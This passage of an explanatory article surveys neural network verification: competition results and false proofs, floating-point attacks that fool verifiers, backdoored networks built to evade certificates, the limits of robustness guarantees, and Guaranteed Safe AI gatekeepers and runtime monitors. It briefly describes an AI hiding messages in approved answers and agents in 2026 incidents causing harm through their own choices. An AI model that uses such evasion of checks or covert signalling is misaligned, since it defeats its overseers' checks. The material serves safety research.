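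SoundnessBench, the set of 60 tasks with hidden counterexamples, comes closer to the scale of image classifiers, with 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 inputs. If a verifier reports a proof for a task with a hidden counterexample, the proof must be wrong. According to the paper that introduced it, SoundnessBench exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

In the competition, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples on this benchmark, vibecheck 39, n2v 14, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT seven. α,β-CROWN took at least 20 seconds to find each one, compared with one to two seconds on TinyImageNet, which suggests that it needed a longer search after its first attack failed. Vibecheck still won the benchmark because α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there. The results list the correct answer to the penalised task as unknown, so the penalty probably came from a counterexample that failed the organisers' check,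 not from a false proof.

NeuralSAT received eight penalties on SoundnessBench, all for tasks with a counterexample. The results do not show whether it claimed false proofs or returned invalid counterexamples. The organisers did not yet use the known answers for scoring, although they plan to explore this. In 2026, a tool therefore lost points for a false proof only if a competitor found the hidden counterexample.

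Most benchmarks offer even less protection against false proofs. ACT reported proofs for the 200 transformer tasks in about one second each, while α,β-CROWN left 77 of the same tasks unsolved after 100 seconds. For those proofs to be correct, ACT would need much tighter bounds for transformers than any other entrant, but on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 tasks, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On the slanted digits, ACT proved all 64 robust tasks but received penalties on seven of the eight tasks with counterexamples. None of this shows that its transformer proofs are wrong, and they earned ACT the full 100 points for that benchmark. Without them, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck would each have gained more than 30 points and kept their places.

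Agreement between tools is some evidence that a proof is correct, especially if their developers wrote the code separately. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 139 TinyImageNet tasks. SuperSimple's agreement with α,β-CROWN is weaker evidence, because both use the same library to compute bounds and would share any bug in it. Only α,β-CROWN gave an answer for two of the slow VGG-16 tasks.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

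Even checking a counterexample can be difficult, because the same network can predict different classes for the same image on different processors. Networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, neighbouring 32-bit numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding gives 1. Different processors may add up a neuron's inputs in different orders and produce slightly different scores, which can change the predicted class if the two highest scores are almost equal.

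In the 2025 competition, some inputs violated the property on one kind of hardware but not on another, according to a message to the participants (Wu 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for such differences and one with a small tolerance. The rankings differed only in fifth and sixth place, where NNV and nnenum swapped.

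A tolerance can make two contradictory answers count as correct. Suppose the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set is 0.00005. The network is robust, and a good verifier can prove it. But if the organisers accept any input with a margin below 0.0001 as a counterexample, another tool can submit one for the same property. A tolerance on the input has a similar effect because it enlarges the perturbation set.

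For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every submitted input to lie exactly within the permitted set. They ran the network on each input using a CPU and fixed software versions. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample earned full points and refuted any claimed proof of that property. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earned full points, but its answer could not be used to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

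Two tools can therefore still both earn points for contradictory answers. One extended benchmark has 50 tasks about a car that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples, a total of 51, so the organisers credited both a proof and a counterexample on at least one task. Neither tool received a penalty, which the new rule permits if the counterexample was valid only within the tolerance.

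### Rounding errors in proofs

Verifiers also round their own calculations. If a program reports a lower bound of 0.000001 on the margin, the exact bound might be slightly negative, and the proof would then be invalid.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which makes the bounds slightly looser. For a neuron with n inputs, a program adds n products, and in 32-bit arithmetic the worst-case rounding error is about n × 6 × 10^−8 times the sum of their absolute values. This is 0.02% of that sum for 4,096 products and 0.9% for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph. Actual errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, but a sound bound has to allow for the worst case.

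PyRAT's developers claim that it is floating-point sound when it runs on a CPU. They entered it on a machine without a GPU in 2025, but on one with a GPU in 2026. PyRAT can use the GPU for larger networks, so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 results.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that an attacker can exploit rounding errors. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a complete verifier could only just prove it robust. They then searched near the edge of the perturbation set and found inputs within it that the network misclassified when run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

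In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger that a complete verifier missed. Much as in the example with 100 million, such a network adds a very large number to a small signal and later subtracts it, and whether the signal is kept or lost depends on how the program rounds. They found that tiny random changes to the weights could defeat this attack, but expected others to be possible.

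Careful rounding inside the verifier only partly solves the problem. It can guarantee that the bounds contain the exact result of the network's formulas, but the deployed network also rounds, and the order of its calculations may depend on the hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks built to detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier tested in the paper was vulnerable. Because these networks were designed to deceive, the results do not show that such errors are common in ordinary networks. The results matter most when the network's supplier has a reason to cheat.

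### Verifying the verifier

Another approach is to prove that the verification program itself is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray did this in 2025 for a certifier based on Lipschitz bounds. They wrote it in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. They also showed that earlier, unverified certifiers of this kind could be unsound in ways an attacker could exploit.

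One weakness was power iteration, the usual method for calculating the spectral norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix, which can give too small a value. The verified certifier instead approaches the norm from above. Let G = WᵀW, and let ‖·‖_F be the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For every positive whole number k,

‖W‖ ≤ (‖G^k‖_F)^(1/(2k)),

and the right-hand side approaches ‖W‖ as k grows. The calculation can stop at any k and still give a sound bound. Repeated squaring reaches large powers quickly. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, six squarings give G^64, and the bound is then at most 3.3% too high.

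A Lipschitz certifier suits this approach because its calculation is simple. But the Dafny proof treats the network's arithmetic as exact, so it does not cover rounding in the deployed network. The Lipschitz bounds also limit how large the certified radii can be. A tool such as α,β-CROWN has far more code, including attacks, splitting rules and GPU routines, and nobody has verified all of it.

For such tools, it may be easier to check each answer than the whole program. The verifier would write out its proof, and a much smaller program would check every step. Researchers have developed this method for Marabou and NeuralSAT, and the competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from all entrants. The proofs could become very large because they must cover every case in the search, which would be 1.1 billion cases for the drone controller.

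## What such certificates say about safety

Even a correct proof establishes only the specified property. Suppose a verifier certifies a car's image classifier on one photograph of a stop sign, taken by the car's camera, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The certificate guarantees that the classification will not change if each colour value in that photograph shifts by at most two brightness levels. It does not show whether the car will stop at stop signs, which is what a passenger wants to know.

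The certificate supports that conclusion only if four other claims are also true. Changes to the sign's image from weather, viewing angle or tampering must stay within the perturbation set. The network's unchanged answer must be correct. The result must also hold for signs that weren't tested. Finally, the rest of the car must respond to a correct answer by stopping.

### Changes outside the ball

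Many harmless changes are very large when measured pixel by pixel. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white, a slight camera movement that shifts the edge by one pixel changes 32 pixels from one extreme to the other in all three colours. The Euclidean length of this change is √96, or 9.8, while the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt was 108/255, or 0.42. Even if the two halves differ by only 5% of the brightness range, the change has a length of 0.49, which still exceeds that radius. Cullen and colleagues also warn that the usual norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

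A larger ball does not solve the problem. Suppose a handwritten 7 is drawn in white strokes two pixels wide on a black background, with a top bar ten pixels long and a stem below it 20 pixels tall. Moving the digit one pixel sideways changes two pixels in each of its 22 rows, a Euclidean distance of √44, or about 6.6. Erasing the bar changes only 20 pixels, a distance of about 4.5, and turns the 7 into a 1. Any ℓ2 ball around the original that contains the shifted 7 therefore also contains the 1, and a classifier certified on that ball labels both as 7.

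A verifier can cover shifts and rotations with a perturbation set in which the angle or distance of the movement varies. Extra layers in front of the network compute the resulting image, as the generator did for the runway camera. But someone has to think of each kind of change and describe it mathematically, and an attacker needs only one kind that nobody listed. The embedding gap makes this harder for text, because a small ball around a sentence's vector rarely contains its paraphrases.

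An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, a pattern that changes the network's answer wherever it appears. If adding the pattern moves an image outside the certified ball, the backdoor can work even when every certificate on clean images is correct.

### A certified answer can be wrong

A certificate can be valid for a wrong answer, even one that an attacker caused. Suppose a clean photograph x has a certified radius r, and an attacker's altered version x′ gets a different label with a certified radius r′. The classifier gives a single answer throughout each certified ball, so the balls cannot overlap, and x and x′ must be at least r + r′ apart. The certificate at x therefore rules out every successful attack of length less than r. But the deployed system receives only x′, and the certificate it computes there is valid for the wrong label.

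Cullen and colleagues' 2025 position paper is about this problem. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest change of class. Researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the input is clean and its label correct. They know this for a test set but not for the inputs to a deployed system. As an extreme case, Cullen and colleagues describe a smoothed classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75. The standard formula certifies a radius of 0.67σ for every input, even though the classifier's output doesn't depend on the input.

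The certificate at x′ is still useful if the attacker's changes have a known maximum length a. If r′ is larger than a, the clean photograph lies inside the ball around x′, so the classifier would have given the same answer without the attack. That answer may still be wrong, and the argument fails if the attacker makes a change longer than a, which no certificate can prevent.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) tested certified classifiers against changes larger than the certified radius but hard for a person to notice. A smoothed ImageNet classifier mislabelled one altered photograph with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. The certificate was still technically correct. On CIFAR-10, altered images had larger average radii than natural ones at all four noise levels, such as 0.65 compared with 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, their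 average radii were smaller at two of the three noise levels. The size of the radius therefore does not reliably show whether an image has been attacked.

Published certificates can also help an attacker, because they show where no attack can succeed. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments on certified classifiers that attacks using this information usually needed smaller changes to the input than comparable attacks. The paper recommends keeping certificates confidential.

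Certified accuracy counts only answers that are both correct and certified, so the classifier that ignores its input would score just 10% on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes. This answers the criticism for comparing classifiers. In deployment, however, inputs have no labels, and a user would want to know how often a certified answer is right. Certified accuracy does not determine this, because it leaves out certified wrong answers.

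De Palma's CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 mislabelled 18.5% of the test images, and the verifier certified correct answers for 64.6%. The share of certified answers that are right could therefore range from 78%, if the verifier could certify every mislabelled image, to 100%, if it could certify none of them. The lower figure is below the network's ordinary accuracy of 81.5%. Researchers can measure the true share on labelled images, but the result applies only to similar images, not to inputs that an attacker chooses.

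Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They reply that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections, so that certificates become what they call security theatre. They offer no evidence for this prediction from users of certified classifiers, and the closest studies they cite concern privacy.

### From tested photographs to new ones

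A new photograph almost never lies within two brightness levels of a tested one at all 3,072 colour values, so it almost always falls outside every certified ball. Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore a statistic about many local proofs. If it is 65% on 10,000 images, and new images come from the same source, we can estimate by ordinary statistical inference that the method would certify a correct answer for about 65% of those too, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

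That inference fails if conditions change. A classifier tested on photographs taken in summer has no certified balls around snow-covered signs, and its certified accuracy on them could be anything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. If a car drives a million miles without a failure, the paper says, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. At exactly that rate, a car would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. But people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and then the earlier miles are no longer representative.

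A system can avoid this extrapolation by certifying each input as it arrives, which Lipschitz certificates are fast enough to do. If the system answers only when the certified radius exceeds ε, and abstains otherwise, two inputs within ε of each other can never receive different answers, since a certificate for either one fixes the label of the other. Cullen and colleagues call this global robustness. It holds over the whole input space, including kinds of image that nobody tested.

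A robustness certificate guarantees only consistency, so a system that always gives the same answer satisfies it, as does one that always abstains. An unfamiliar scene may cause many abstentions, and an attacker can cause more. A photo-sorting program can leave these cases to a person, but a car approaching a junction must act even when its network abstains.

### The rest of the system

A car with a perfect classifier can still fail to stop because its camera is dirty or its brakes are worn. Engineers usually deal with such failures by adding redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of detecting objects with several kinds of sensor. If each of two detectors fails at most once in 1,000 cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million. But if an attacker puts a sticker on a sign that fools both detectors, the failures are no longer independent,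 and the joint rate may be as high as one in 1,000. A proof about one detector does not show whether this can happen, because it depends on how both detectors behave.

The certificate itself may also be wrong because of rounding errors or bugs in the verifier, and certificates from randomized smoothing have a stated chance of error.

Systems that act over many steps can fail without any perturbation. A norm-bounded certificate covers only small changes to an input, so it would not have covered the agent incidents that AI laboratories reported in 2026, which resulted from a series of choices the agents made.

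### Properties that engineers can state

Certificates are stronger evidence of safety when the property specifies the correct behaviour and covers a whole range of operating conditions. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can write this as limits on the five inputs and an inequality between the output scores. A proof then covers every encounter within those limits, so nobody has to extrapolate from test points. It can certify a wrong answer only if the engineers wrote the wrong rule.

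The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied the use of such proofs in a 2023 report called ForMuLA. Their example is a network that estimates a mechanical component's remaining life from sensor readings. Kaulen and colleagues list networks of this kind from Collins Aerospace among the 2025 competition's tasks. Verifiers can check that a small error in the readings changes the estimate only slightly, and that readings indicating more wear do not raise it. A network that always outputs 500 hours would pass both checks, so engineers still have to test accuracy on data from real components.

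A controller also needs a guarantee that extends over time. Engineers can obtain one from a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state of the system. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

V(next state) < V(current state).

If this holds at every state where V is at most c, except the target, then V can never rise above c, so a system that starts in this region stays there. For the continuous functions used in practice, the system also approaches the target.

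For example, let x be a system's distance from its target, positive on one side and negative on the other. Without control, x grows by 20% at each step. The controller pushes back by x, but by no more than 1 in either direction. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute this push:

u(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

The next state is 1.2x − u(x), and V is the absolute value of x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the next state is 0.2x, which is closer to the target. If x is larger than 1, the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x exactly when x is below 5. The same argument applies to negative x. The proof therefore covers every start between −5 and 5, and beyond that range the controller is too weak to bring the system back.

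For realistic systems, V is often a neural network too, and a verifier uses branch and bound to bound the change in V. The 22-hour proof for the drone controller was of this type. Finding a suitable V is usually harder than checking one. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current plan of a British research programme, therefore proposes that AI systems search for such certificates and a small, trusted program check them.

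Research tools for verifying networks that control a system over time have their own annual comparison. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives that year's results from four tools on 12 benchmarks. Like the Lyapunov proof, such results depend on equations that describe how the controlled system moves.

### Language models and the definition of harm

In the verification competition, a specification combines conditions on a network's inputs and outputs using "and" and "or". It can state, for example, that one class must score higher than another. There is no agreed formula that separates a language model's harmful replies from its harmless ones. The same instructions for opening a lock can help a burglar or a tenant who has lost a key, so the text of a reply is not enough to determine whether the reply causes harm.

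Formal specifications can substitute for safety, but proving them establishes less. A rule that a model must never output a particular password is precise, but a model that follows it could still reveal the password backwards or in code. A specification could instead require that a second network give every reply a low score for harmfulness. A proof would then show that every reply gets a low score, but some replies could still be harmful because the second network can score them incorrectly.

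Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to formalise in general. They point to theoretical definitions based on causation, and suggest that a verifier could use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. To decide whether a reply would cause harm under these definitions, the verifier needs a description of the reply's likely consequences as well as its text.

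### Guarantees about a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, includes such a description. Its world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The 17 authors include Christian Szegedy, whose group named adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*.

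Testing can miss flaws in an AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer can also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They argue that developers of sufficiently powerful systems should have to show, in numbers, that the risk is acceptably low. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark goes further and says artificial general intelligence should be banned unless its developers provide such numbers, just as untested medicines are banned.

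The proof for the small controller above depends on the world model. If x grows by 30% per step instead of 20%, a system that starts at 4 moves to 4.2 and keeps drifting away, even though the proof covered every start up to 5. The proof is correct, but its equation doesn't describe the real system. An engineer who is unsure of the growth rate can use a model in which it varies from step to step anywhere between 10% and 30%. The proof then covers only starts between about −3.3 and 3.3, but it holds for all of those growth rates. Researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it includes everything the real system might do and some things it never does.

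Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the threats that matter most. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) names critiques by Andrew Dickson (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial. A central example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson argues, in Ammann's account, that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating an entire body at the level of molecules. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that such plans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

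Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies that a safe model does not have to be exact. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she argues, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that it is beyond current abilities. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests something simpler in the comments on her post. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more feasible, but the board would have to judge what is dangerous, and the proof would not cover that judgement.

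People also disagree about how strong the guarantee has to be. Some critics thought the goal was a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can allow a small probability of harm, as long as the verifier can bound it. The original paper's definition supports him, since it includes probability bounds as well as absolute proofs. Such a bound is still only as reliable as the world model it is based on.

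### Checking outputs instead of networks

Omohundro agrees with the critics that bounding the internal values of a large transformer is unlikely to be practical. He proposes instead to put a gatekeeper, a small program, between the AI system and the world. The AI may compute its answer in any way, but it must supply a proof that the answer meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets the answer through only if the proof is valid. Because the gatekeeper checks only the proof, no verifier has to compute bounds through thousands of hidden dimensions.

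An answer that meets the specification could still contain a hidden message or manipulate its reader. Ammann therefore suggests that the AI also prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only whether to give the answer, and that choice conveys at most one bit of information. If a task has a million acceptable answers, the choice among them can convey about 20 bits.

One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work has answers that can be proved correct and unique, and how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann's post gives no figure for the share, but she accepts that the approach suits some fields better than others. Electricity grids and supply chains are good candidates because their operators understand how these systems behave. The approach is less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people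 do, and she does not consider it promising for chatbots because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety.

Another critic in the comments, who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, accuses its advocates of citing narrow, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, and powerful general ones to argue that they are necessary. Ammann's own list of suitable fields lends the accusation some support, although she argues that many narrow applications together could still reduce the risk considerably, for example by securing critical infrastructure.

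A runtime monitor, which watches the deployed system for unexpected behaviour, can be useful even alongside a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor can test that model. The same critic sees a contradiction in combining the two, arguing that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless. Suppose the controller's proof assumes growth of 10% to 30% per step, but the true rate is 40%. From a state of 2, the model predicts a next state between 1.2 and 1.6. The monitor observes 1.8 and raises an alarm, and the controller can still recover, because at this growth rate it can bring the system back from any state below 2.5. From a state of 3, which the proof also covered, the next state is 3.2 and the alarm comes too late. A monitor helps only if the system is still recoverable when the alarm sounds. Ammann describes designs that require this, by proving at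 each step that a simpler backup controller could still take over.

### From gatekeepers to verified software

Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice that either side discusses. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

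David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the programme had dropped plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme moved £18 million from this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely". The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

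Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems such as power grids and water supplies. Software is a favourable case because its rules are already written in a formal language, so the world model can be much simpler than one for a virus or a conversation. An earlier American military research programme, HACMS, had shown that formally verified software could be meaningfully more secure, although it took a great deal of labour, which AI may reduce.

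Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, people will have to focus on checking the specifications and assumptions. Her plan leaves open how a regulator or customer could know that a proof applies to the system they are evaluating and not to another version. For instance, a certificate for one set of weights may not hold after the developer fine-tunes the network.
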